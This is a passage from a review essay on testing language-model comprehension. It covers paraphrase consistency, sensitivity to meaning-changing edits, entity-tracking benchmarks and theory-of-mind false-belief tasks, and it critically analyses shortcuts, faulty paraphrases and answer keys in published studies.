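Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the first half of the test on 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and six sizes of the open Qwen 3 family. They used roughly 2,800 questions from two factual sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, with an average of about eight paraphrases per question. The models answered with randomness switched off, so any difference between answers had to come from the wording.

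Average accuracy was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. Faghih and colleagues also calculated a *mismatch rate*, the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. This reached 23.3%, for the smallest Qwen model on MATH-500. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 13.9%.

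Rewording questions can change many of a model's individual results without changing its average accuracy, because the changes can cancel out. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then after rewording gets 12 of those wrong and 12 of the others right, its accuracy is still 60% although 24 results have changed.

Some of the mismatches reveal little about understanding. Graders could mark answers to the factual questions as right, wrong or not attempted. One small Qwen model got 1.1% of SimpleQA right in the original wording and 0.6% by majority vote, so right answers can account for at most 1.7 points of its 21.8% mismatch rate. In nearly all the other mismatches, it must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which means the wording affected whether it guessed.

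GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of only 3.1% on GSM8K, although 15.1% of its sets of wordings contained at least one result that differed from the others. The second figure is less serious than it sounds, because a model that made random errors on 2% of wordings would show some disagreement in about 17% of sets of nine wordings and about 11% of sets of six. This percentage grows with the number of paraphrases, so it is not comparable between studies that use different numbers of them. The pairwise score defined above avoids this problem.

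Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, compared each original question with five paraphrases. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Averaged over the models, between 15% and 30% of the questions on each benchmark got at least two different answers across the six versions. Most models also did somewhat worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, but their ranking hardly changed.

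Among the larger models, consistency rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.79), but among those with up to 15 billion parameters it fell as accuracy rose (−0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat the same answer because they take in so little of the question. Their accuracy figures support this, since the six weakest models scored at about the level of chance and within a point of one another on every benchmark, as they would if each always picked the same option.

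### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, a model that understands it should change its answer, and the experimenter will wrongly record an inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this more carefully than most researchers. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model to check *entailment* in both directions, meaning that the original had to follow from the paraphrase and vice versa.

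Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA but only 92.4% of those from GSM8K. If the other 7.6% of GSM8K paraphrases were faulty and spread randomly, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The mismatch rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1, but rose from 17.70% to 18.78% for the smallest Qwen model. They conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. This is true of the overall pattern, but for the strongest models between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency disappeared. As models improve, the remaining errors in the paraphrases will make up more of the mismatch rate.

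Other studies check their paraphrases less rigorously. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions, but manual inspection found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information. Lunardi and colleagues defend their paraphrases partly by pointing out that the number of distinct answers rose steadily with each one they added. That number can never fall as wordings accumulate, and faulty paraphrases would also raise it. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first paraphrase and the fifth, which is better evidence, though two equally faulty sets could also produce that result.

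Researchers also disagree about how much meaning a paraphrase has to keep. In *Brittlebench*, a test of how small changes to a prompt affect accuracy, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a rewording if the right answer stays the same and all the information needed to find it is still there. "Ben has yet to repay the ten euros he borrowed from Carla" passes under this rule. It would fail a stricter check that requires each sentence to entail the other, because Ben could owe Carla ten euros for a pizza without having borrowed anything. For a test of understanding, the looser rule seems good enough if somebody checks each rewording against the question being asked.

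Searching for the most damaging paraphrase makes it harder to check that the meaning is unchanged. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to write paraphrases that expose factual errors. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still failed on many questions when one wrong answer in five counted as failure. A search like this will tend to find paraphrases whose meaning has changed, since those are the most likely to change an answer.

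### Results on newer models

Ordinary rewording now barely lowers some models' accuracy on average. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues compared three kinds of paraphrase (new words, new syntax and free rewriting) and recorded the largest drop in accuracy among them. This drop averaged 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Typos and spacing errors lowered the two models' accuracy more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and they note that its tidy, standard phrasing may have made some questions easier.

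Their method also separates difficult questions from unstable answers. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which a model gets question i right. Then:

variance of the marks = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A model that is right 80% of the time has a total variance of 0.16. The second term is zero if the model gets the same 80% of questions right in every wording, and it is the whole 0.16 if the model gets every question right in 80% of its wordings. In the real data, the second term made up as much as half of a model's total variance. It includes the effects of typos and other surface changes as well as paraphrases. It also includes any randomness in the answers, because each prompt ran only once.

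*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests paraphrases and small changes of meaning together. Gu and Chen wrote 350 logic questions, each with four reworded versions. Most versions keep the same answer, for instance by replacing "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" with its *contrapositive*, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". One version adds a negation that reverses the answer. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of cases in which a model got both the original and the reworded question right.

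| Model | Original right | All five right | Passive voice | Contrapositive | Double negation | Reversing negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini had almost no trouble with the passive voice. It was inconsistent mainly on rewordings that rearrange the logic, which take some reasoning to recognise as equivalent. Failing on these is therefore weaker evidence of dependence on surface form than failing on a synonym. People also have trouble with stacked negatives, and Casto and colleagues expect complicated wording to make listeners less likely to build any model of the situation.

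With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's score for getting all five versions right rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation but, oddly, fell from 92% to 20% on questions about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen marked every one of those answers wrong. If some of these questions ask whether "some" follows from "all", that answer may have been correct. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" can be true when there are no unicorns, and then "Some unicorns are white" is false. An unsuitable answer key can make a model look inconsistent, just as a faulty paraphrase can.

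These models are all at least a generation behind the strongest ones of December 2026, so the scores may already be too low. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on choices in dilemmas. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and two judges accepted 262 of the rewrites. The experiment found no reliable change in how often four models made a particular kind of choice. But a stable overall rate can hide changes that cancel out. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), which tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue, rewording had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed.

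### Edits that should change the answer

Researchers have studied sensitivity less than consistency, although it was a concern before chatbots. In 2019 Yuan Zhang, Jason Baldridge and Luheng He published PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Programs trained on earlier datasets to spot paraphrases got fewer than 40% of the pairs right, because many of the pairs shared most of their words but had different meanings. Training on pairs like these raised accuracy to 85%.

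Matt Gardner and colleagues generalised the idea in 2020 with *contrast sets*. They had experts on ten existing datasets edit the test items by hand, in small ways that usually changed the right answer. For example, a film review might keep its length, subject and style but change from praise to complaint. Models did worse on the edited items, by up to 25% in some cases. The original items contained regularities that let a program find the answer without reading closely, and the edits removed many of them.

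*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) collects two kinds of error made by language models of the chatbot era. In some cases, irrelevant changes of wording altered a model's response. In others, models did a task successfully even though the instructions were irrelevant or misleading. Such success is a warning, because it means the model was not relying on what the instructions said.

A model can also give stable answers under rewording and still do badly on the other half of the test. In *RULEBREAKERS* (2024), models had to apply a logical rule to some problems and recognise that applying it to others would clash with common knowledge. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27b were among the models least affected by the phrasing of the question, but they had the lowest accuracy on matched pairs of problems. Among the tissue-image systems, SlideChat gave the most stable answers under rewording. It also lost no accuracy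 when the experimenters removed the image or swapped in the wrong one, so its stability can hardly have come from understanding the image.

### Very simple comprehension questions

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) uses 40 questions about who did what to whom. One follows the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy (yes). Another follows "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks whether anyone kissed Molly (no). Half of the correct answers are yes, so always answering yes would score 50%. Matching keywords would do no better on items like these, because the second text mentions both Molly and kissing even though the answer is no.

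The researchers asked seven models, including ChatGPT-4, Bard and Llama 2, each question three times between December 2023 and February 2024. As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 did best, with 83% right, while Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%. The models gave the same answer all three times on between 66% (Bard) and 83% (Falcon) of the questions. Of the 400 people who took the same test, 51 made no mistakes. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models* (2023), an earlier test of grammatical judgement, three of these researchers had already reported that models tended to answer yes.

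*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the original study, argues that it overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated the models'. In 40% of the items, the question is about an act that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging. If Molly kissed Donna, a reader may reasonably assume that Donna kissed her back, but the answer key required "no". People, Bard and Gemini all made more errors on these items.

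Rakshit and colleagues also asked 350 new people to check the models' longer replies. For 245 of the 840 replies, at least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original marking. They thought 191 replies marked wrong were right, and 54 marked right were wrong. Corrections on that scale would raise the models' accuracy on longer replies by about 16 points.

When Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to newer models in December 2025, o1-mini and GPT-5 got every one right. Even Llama 2, from the original study, gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on all 40 items. A bias towards yes cannot explain this, because it would have made the model get half the items wrong. The original direct answers seem to have understated what Llama 2 could extract from the sentences. The title's claim that models are insensitive to meaning may have described how some chatbots answered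 in 2023, but it is out of date for these 40 questions.

### What people do

The new human scores in the reply were lower than the original 90%. Of 120 people, those who could see the text and the question together got 85% right, and those who saw the question only after the text was gone got 73%. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% and 90% to two easy attention checks, which they believe the original average included. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. The checks made up only 5% of the trials, so even including them would add less than one point to the 85%, and the gap remains unexplained.

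People in the original study almost never changed their answer when a question was repeated, though they may simply have remembered their earlier answer and given it again. Rakshit and colleagues declined to compare people and models on this kind of stability. In a model, it depends largely on how much randomness the experimenter allows, and repeating a question in the same conversation can act as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

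Paraphrasing a question can change people's answers too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites survey research from the 1980s in which equivalent wordings of a question produced different response patterns. But surveys mostly measure opinions, and someone without a firm opinion may rely on the wording in a way that someone who knows where the key is would not.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared how much people and models changed their ratings of short scenarios when rewording altered the meaning. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, Llama 3.1's by 1.18 and GPT-4's by 0.42. A large shift is not necessarily correct, but GPT-4 seems to have missed distinctions that mattered to people.

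There is no direct comparison in which people and models answer the same paraphrased questions about the same texts. The large studies by Faghih, Lunardi, Romanou and their colleagues report consistency for models only. A human version would have to spread the wordings over several sessions, or people would recognise the question. It would also have to repeat some questions unchanged, to show how often people switch answers for reasons other than wording. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a model's mismatch rate of 3% is worse than an attentive person's.

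### What a shallow reader can pass

If shallow representations are as abstract as Casto and colleagues believe, a system with no situation model could be perfectly consistent under paraphrase. A reader who knows how people use "owe", "repay" and "borrow" can tell that the two sentences about Ben's debt mean the same thing without any idea what a debt is like.

Sensitivity rules out more shortcuts, but a model can still tell "Ben owes Carla" from "Carla owes Ben" with only a correct textbase, because the two sentences state different propositions. The same applies to the Mary and Lucy example. When GPT-5 answers all 40 questions correctly, it has worked out who did what to whom from the grammar, which Casto and colleagues count as part of shallow understanding. Many benchmark questions also describe no situation. SimpleQA questions test recall of stored facts, so changing their wording tests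 how reliably a model can retrieve those facts.

A failure is more informative than a pass once the experimenter has ruled out faulty paraphrases, a wrong answer key and random variation. If a model's answer changes when "owes" is replaced with "has yet to repay", the model is relying on the wording, at least for that question. It may still represent other situations accurately, or this one when the wording is easier.

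A harder version of the test changes something the reader has to infer. Changing "on" to "beside" in the sentence about the turtles and the log affects whether the fish swam beneath the log, which neither version states. An experimenter can paraphrase both versions to check that the answers depend on the layout rather than the particular words.

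## Tracking objects through a story

A story doesn't always state where an object is, so the reader may have to work it out from the events, as with the shed key in Ana's story. *Entity tracking* means following where things are and what state they are in as a text proceeds. It is convenient to test because each question has a short, definite answer and a program can generate thousands of new stories with their answers. Changing a single event can also change the answer while leaving most of the wording the same.

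Some stories demand much more tracking than others. After each event, the location of an object follows a simple rule:

location after the event = the event's destination, if the event moved the object; otherwise, the location before the event

If every sentence that moves the object also names it, a reader can skip almost the whole story and copy the destination from the last such sentence. This shortcut fails if a sentence can move the object without naming it. A reader of Ana's story can tell that the key left the kitchen only by already knowing that it was in the tin.

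### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that much of the later work uses or criticises. They first re-examined a 2021 experiment in which a small classifier predicted the contents of seven beakers from a model's internal activity after each instruction to pour or drain. It was right about 75% of the time. But an instruction affected at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers still held what they had held at the start. Many of the others were empty after an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which alone reveals the answer. Only 12.4% of the cases required combining several events, and the classifier got 3.1% of those right.

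Kim and Schuster wanted a task in which objects have no usual place, no single phrase reveals the answer, and the worked examples shown to a model don't resemble the test items too closely. Their task uses seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. A program writes a description of the starting contents, followed by as many as 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains", and gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others.

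In one of their items, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The table follows three of the boxes.

| Operation | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | guitar | chemical | glass, knife |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | guitar | chemical, glass | knife |
| Put the gift into Box 5 | guitar | chemical, glass | knife |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | empty | chemical, glass | knife, guitar |
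| Put the milk into Box 4 | empty | chemical, glass, milk | knife, guitar |
| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3 | empty | chemical, glass, milk | knife, guitar |

The right answer is the knife and the guitar. Copying the opening description gives the glass and the knife. Listing everything mentioned with Box 6 wrongly includes the glass, and using only the latest operation on Box 6 leaves out the knife.

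Even so, a reader can solve this item by looking only at the sentences that mention Box 6, adding and crossing off objects. Kim and Schuster prevented this shortcut with a version that includes operations such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". If Box 2 held the tea, the tea is now in Box 6, though no sentence mentions the tea moving. Another version has guitars of different colours, and "the guitar" means whichever one is in the box at that moment.

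The tests covered models available in January 2023. GPT-3 and two sizes of Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's starting contents. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 did much better, and was still right about more than a quarter of the boxes affected by seven operations. It did only slightly worse when the worked examples used different objects and phrasing from the test. On the two harder versions, it could track a few changes, but its accuracy soon approached that of guessing among the objects mentioned alongside the box. GPT-4 did considerably better on all the versions, but also got worse as operations accumulated.

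GPT-3.5 had been trained on a large amount of computer code as well as ordinary text, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this made the difference. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing open models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of DeepSeek and of the two larger Llama 2 models were consistently better at tracking boxes whose contents had changed, but the gains were slight for the smallest Llama 2 model and for Gemma. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

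Their results also show that an overall average is a poor summary, because the original Llama 7B got 97.9% of boxes right when no operation had affected them and 4.3% when at least one had.

Training on code may improve tracking because following a program requires keeping track of what its variables hold. It might also only make models better at the boxes task, which reads rather like a program. These comparisons can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the models tested are now several generations old.

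### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes task was closer to a puzzle than to ordinary reading. They generated short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves things between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. Level 1 has one object in one container, and at level 2 the object moves to a second container. Level 3 has two objects and three containers, level 4 has three of each, and level 5 has four of each. In one level 4 story, Anna puts a postcard into the box, notices a scarf in the basket, moves the scarf to the drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch into the box. The question can be about any of the three objects.

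In the explicit task, people and models had to name the object's final container. In the implicit task, people chose between two answers, while models were scored on which of two continuations they gave the higher probability. In both continuations the character later picks up the object, but she takes it from the correct container in only one.

The 48 participants, all native English speakers, read stories from levels 1 to 4. They answered 75.3% of the explicit questions and 79.3% of the implicit ones correctly. Explicit accuracy fell from 87.2% at level 1 to 65.0% at level 4, and implicit accuracy fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. Judging from the implicit average, participants scored about 77% on implicit questions at levels 2 and 3 combined, so nearly all of the decline in implicit accuracy came as soon as the story went beyond a single placement.

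More complex stories are also longer, and people may forget what they read first. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore varied whether the question was about an object from early or late in the story. Complexity still predicted errors after they allowed for the object's position, and position had no reliable effect.

This control is incomplete because an object and its container can appear at different positions in the story. In all six printed level 4 stories, the third object goes into the same container as the first, so the last container mentioned is the correct answer for both the earliest and the latest object. If the other stories follow the printed patterns, a reader who always named the last container would get 78% of a participant's explicit questions right, slightly more than people did. People can't have relied on this strategy alone, because it always works at level 1 and they made errors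 there. Longer stories also always had more objects or movements, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of complexity and length.

Larger language models did better. On the implicit task, where guessing scores 50%, accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model already matched human performance. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, scored close to the maximum at every level of complexity. Smaller models, like people, did worse on more complex stories. The smallest OLMo 2 model lost 18 points as complexity increased, compared with 7 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

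Instruction tuning mainly changed whether a model could give its answer in the required form. Pythia has no tuned versions, and its base models did no better than chance on the explicit task, in which a model has to name the container. Tuned OLMo 2 models scored 55.3% on this task with 1 billion parameters, 65.6% with 13 billion and 93.5% with 32 billion. Only the largest tuned model in this family beat people on it. The claim that a very small model tracks objects at a human level is based only on the implicit task.

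The smallest OLMo 2 model's implicit score fell after tuning, but the model may have tracked objects as well as before. Tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text, and a model trained to answer requests may give less reliable probabilities for the next sentence of a story.

A model might also guess from familiar pairings, such as keys and boxes. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the ordinary objects with nonsense words such as "rint" and "kel", or with improbable things such as a squid, a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories probabilities at least 100 million times lower, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. This is good evidence that they were not relying on familiar pairings. It doesn't exclude shortcuts based on the structure of the story, which work equally well with the replacements.

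### Shortcuts in the printed examples

Drożdż and Heilbron print 22 items, one explicit and one implicit for each of the 11 combinations of level and target object. A reader can answer each one by copying the last container in the last sentence that names the object. No object in these stories is moved without being named, so none of the stories leaves the final location unstated as Ana's story does.

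Cruder strategies also do well. The table shows how many of the 11 items of each kind they would get right on average, with a guess wherever a strategy doesn't give an answer. For the implicit items, the figures are based only on the container from which each continuation takes the object.

| Strategy | Explicit items | Implicit items |
|---|---|---|
| Any container the story has named | 4.2 | 7 |
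| The last container in the story | 6 | 8 |
| A container that shared a sentence with the object | 7 | 10 |
| The last container in the last sentence naming the object | 11 | 11 |

Some of the wrong continuations mention containers that are not in the story. In one level 1 story, a photo goes into a bag, and in the wrong continuation the character takes it from the drawer and puts it into the box. A model that merely favours words already in the story would tend to reject this continuation. The problem is unavoidable at level 1, because the story names only one container and any wrong starting place has to be new.

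The same flaw appears in four of the 11 implicit items, but its effect is probably modest. In three, the wrong continuation takes the object from an unmentioned container, and in the fourth it puts the object into one. In three of the four, the correct continuation also ends at an unmentioned container, so a preference for familiar words counts against both continuations. The other seven items mention only containers from the story.

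Simple association is a more serious problem. In nine of the 11 items, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container it was never in, and no sentence of the story mentions the two together. A reader who remembered only which objects and containers had appeared in the same sentence would pick the right continuation in all nine. This reader would score about 83% on the mix of implicit questions that people answered, while the people scored 79.3%.

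This shortcut can't fully explain the models' results. It works perfectly at levels 4 and 5 and is useless at level 2, where the wrong continuation takes the object from the container it has just left. But Drożdż and Heilbron report that the models did worse as complexity increased. A model that looked for the latest sentence about the object could produce that pattern if it made more mistakes when there were more objects and containers to confuse.

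The 410-million-parameter model matched people's implicit scores, but that does not establish that it built a situation model. The result shows that a small model trained only to predict text can connect an object with its current container despite several distracting sentences. The 70-million-parameter model could barely do this, so the items are not so easy that any model can solve them. No one has tested whether the larger model could find Ana's key.

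A stricter item would offer two containers that the object might plausibly have reached, and would move the object without naming it. Suppose Dora puts a ring into a bag. In one version, she empties the bag into the drawer and then puts the bag into the basket. In the other, she puts the full bag into the drawer and then moves the bag to the basket. The ring ends up in the drawer in the first version and in the basket in the second, but the last sentence that names the ring mentions only the bag as a container. The experimenter would also compare only the probabilities of "drawer" and "basket", because a full continuation adds a later destination unrelated to where the ring is now.

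Comparing probabilities can mislead even if the stories are sound. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained models scored about 42% on an entity-tracking test for small models, far above the nominal chance level. The scoring method favoured some answers because of their length and word frequency. Scores were lowest on items with no operations and highest on items with five, the opposite of what tracking would produce.

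Trained models sometimes score no higher than that. In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), one small model's entity-tracking score ranged from 28.7% to 40.9% when only the learning rate changed. The tidying stories are less prone to this problem because the paired continuations have the same length and nearly the same words. Running an untrained Pythia model on them would still be a useful check and would take little compute.

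### Comparing people with models

People read each tidying story for up to 40 seconds and then had 15 seconds to read and answer the question from memory. The models could still use the whole story when they answered. Having to remember the story was probably a bigger difficulty than the reading limit, because a level 4 story has only about 55 words and most adults could read it twice in 40 seconds. Kim and Schuster had argued that people should be able to reread the text in such comparisons, since models can. They found the boxes task easy themselves with the description in front of them, but they didn't test anyone else.

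Some of the human errors probably had little to do with tracking. At level 1, where someone puts one object into one container, people still got 13% of the explicit questions wrong. Inattention seems the most likely reason, and it must have lowered scores on the harder stories too.

Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task from the analysis of that task, which removed seven people from the explicit results and five from the implicit ones. The exclusions raised the human average, so they can't explain why the models did better. They also wouldn't have removed everyone who was guessing, because a person who guessed on all 18 implicit questions would still have a 59% chance of scoring at least 50%.

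The overall averages for people and models also cover different mixtures of stories. Levels 1 and 2 supplied 44% of the questions for people but only 18% of those for models, which were also tested on level 5. This makes the models' averages look slightly worse. A model that "exceeds human performance" here has done better than people who read a story once and could not go back to it. Attentive adults with the text in view and no time limit would probably make very few mistakes.

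### Longer stories and harder updates

The largest models in that experiment scored almost perfectly, so testing current models requires harder material. One method is to hide a simple story in a long text. *BABILong* (2024) scatters sentences such as "Sandra moved to the kitchen" through passages from books. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, had the most trouble when the relevant sentences were in the middle of the text.

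*PERK* (2025) uses a similar test, in which one sentence might reveal who has an apple and another where that person went, so the reader has to infer where the apple is. A harder set includes questions such as where the football was before it was in the garden, which require three facts. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), even frontier models still had room to improve on such questions. However, the hidden sentences look nothing like the surrounding prose. A model that can pick them out has only a very short story left to follow, so much of the difficulty may be in finding the sentences.

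Whole novels avoid this problem. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 novels, averaging about 150,000 tokens, and 870 multiple-choice questions about facts that change during the book. A model answers the same questions again after every 2,000 tokens, and the right answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. Gemini 3 Pro was right 75.5% of the time on the novels and 66.3% on a synthetic set made from location stories like those in *BABILong*. It scored 55.6% on the synthetic questions whose answers changed most often.

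Repeated questions reveal errors that a single question at the end would miss. In an analysis of some of the smaller or older models, they switched to a wrong answer an average of 32% of the time when the right answer had stayed the same. Some models changed their answers too readily, while others stuck to outdated ones. The synthetic stories give cleaner evidence than the novels, because a model may remember a well-known book from its training.

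Accuracy can fall steeply over many events even if a model handles each one well. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, describe this with a simple formula. If a model updates the situation correctly with probability p at each of N steps, and the errors are independent, then:

probability of still being right after N steps = p^N

If p is 0.93, the formula gives 70% accuracy after five steps and 3% after 50. Raising p to 0.987 gives 94% and 52%. In one of their tasks, models followed symbols around a 3 × 3 grid as it rotated and shifted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model with an estimated p of 0.929, was right 58% of the time after five steps and 10% after 50, so the formula fits only roughly. We would therefore expect accuracy to decline over many steps even for a reader who has a situation model but updates it slightly imperfectly.

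Chapra and colleagues also compared the models' written steps with the correct ones. Across the grid and two other tasks, 14.5% of the correct final answers came after at least one wrong step. A tracking test gives stronger evidence if it also checks whether the model has the state of the story right along the way.

The kind of update matters as well as the number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts tracking problems into four levels with the help of examples from programming:

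| Kind of update | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | let x = 4 | the one assignment |
| New value replaces old | x = 4, later x = 2 | the latest assignment |
| New value depends on old | x = x + 5 | the previous value of x |
| Variables exchange values | swap x and y | the current values of both |

In these terms, the printed tidying stories only replace old values with new ones. "She moved the key to the box" sets the key's location to "box" whatever it was before, so the latest sentence about an object is enough to locate it. Moving the contents of one box into another is harder. If box C is empty, moving the contents of A into C, then B's into A, and then C's into B swaps what A and B held. The version of the boxes task with such operations can therefore include StateBench's hardest kind of update.

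Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on StateBench when values were fixed or simply replaced. When new values depended on old ones, or variables exchanged values, all four fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Long sequences of dependent updates therefore remain difficult for some of the best systems of autumn 2026.

Rewording the same problem also changed how well the open models in the study performed. Some small ones solved nearly all of the easiest problems in one format but scored near chance when the variables were presented as spreadsheet cells. A model with a reliable representation of the situation should not depend so heavily on the format.

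StateBench also counts the steps at which a changed value could affect the final answer, and this count can be used to compare stories. Each of the 22 printed tidying items has one such step, the last movement of the target object. Ana's story has two, because the key would also end up somewhere else if she had dropped it into a jar that stayed on the shelf. In a long sequence of swaps, almost every step can affect the answer.

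Models that fail on StateBench may still be able to represent an ordinary story. Few people could follow thousands of swaps without notes, yet people understand novels. A more useful test would compare people and current models on short stories with several unnamed movements, with the text available to both. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) investigates how models arrive at their answers internally, but the behavioural comparison is still missing. Even perfect scores would cover only one part of comprehension. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that models much larger than the smallest one to succeed in their study have fallen short of people at finding plot holes.

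## Tracking what characters know

To predict where Ana will look for the key, a reader has to notice that she was out when her brother carried the tin away, not just know that the key is in the cellar. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know *theory of mind*. Their best-known test of it is the *false belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In this task, a character leaves an object somewhere, someone else moves it while the character is away, and the reader has to say where the character will look for it.

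*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) includes a typical story. David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David stores it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. The table shows where the wine is and where each character thinks it is.

| Event | Where the wine is | Where David thinks it is | Where Marta thinks it is |
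|---|---|---|---|
| David stores the wine | garage | garage | garage |
| David goes out | garage | garage | garage |
| Marta moves the wine | fridge | garage | fridge |
| David comes home | fridge | garage | fridge |

In a second version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so he also thinks it is in the fridge. A character's belief follows a rule much like the one for the object itself:

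belief after the event = the new location, if the character saw or heard about the move; otherwise, the belief before the event

The reader therefore needs a model of the scene and, within it, a record of which events each character knows about. One question about David can't test both. Someone who remembers only where David put the wine will say "garage" without knowing that it has moved, and so will someone who assumes that characters in such stories are always wrong. In the second version the right answer is "fridge", so both of them would get it wrong.

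A subtler shortcut works for both versions of the wine story. The reader finds the last sentence that has David as its subject and says where the wine is, then copies that location. This is close to tracking what David saw, but it would fail if Marta phoned him about the wine.

### High scores and small alterations

In early 2023, language models seemed to pass this kind of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 newly written tasks, half about moved objects and half about containers with the wrong label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". In the first version of the study, the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language.

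Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested eight small changes to two of the stories. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, the figure was 98%. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself.

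Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

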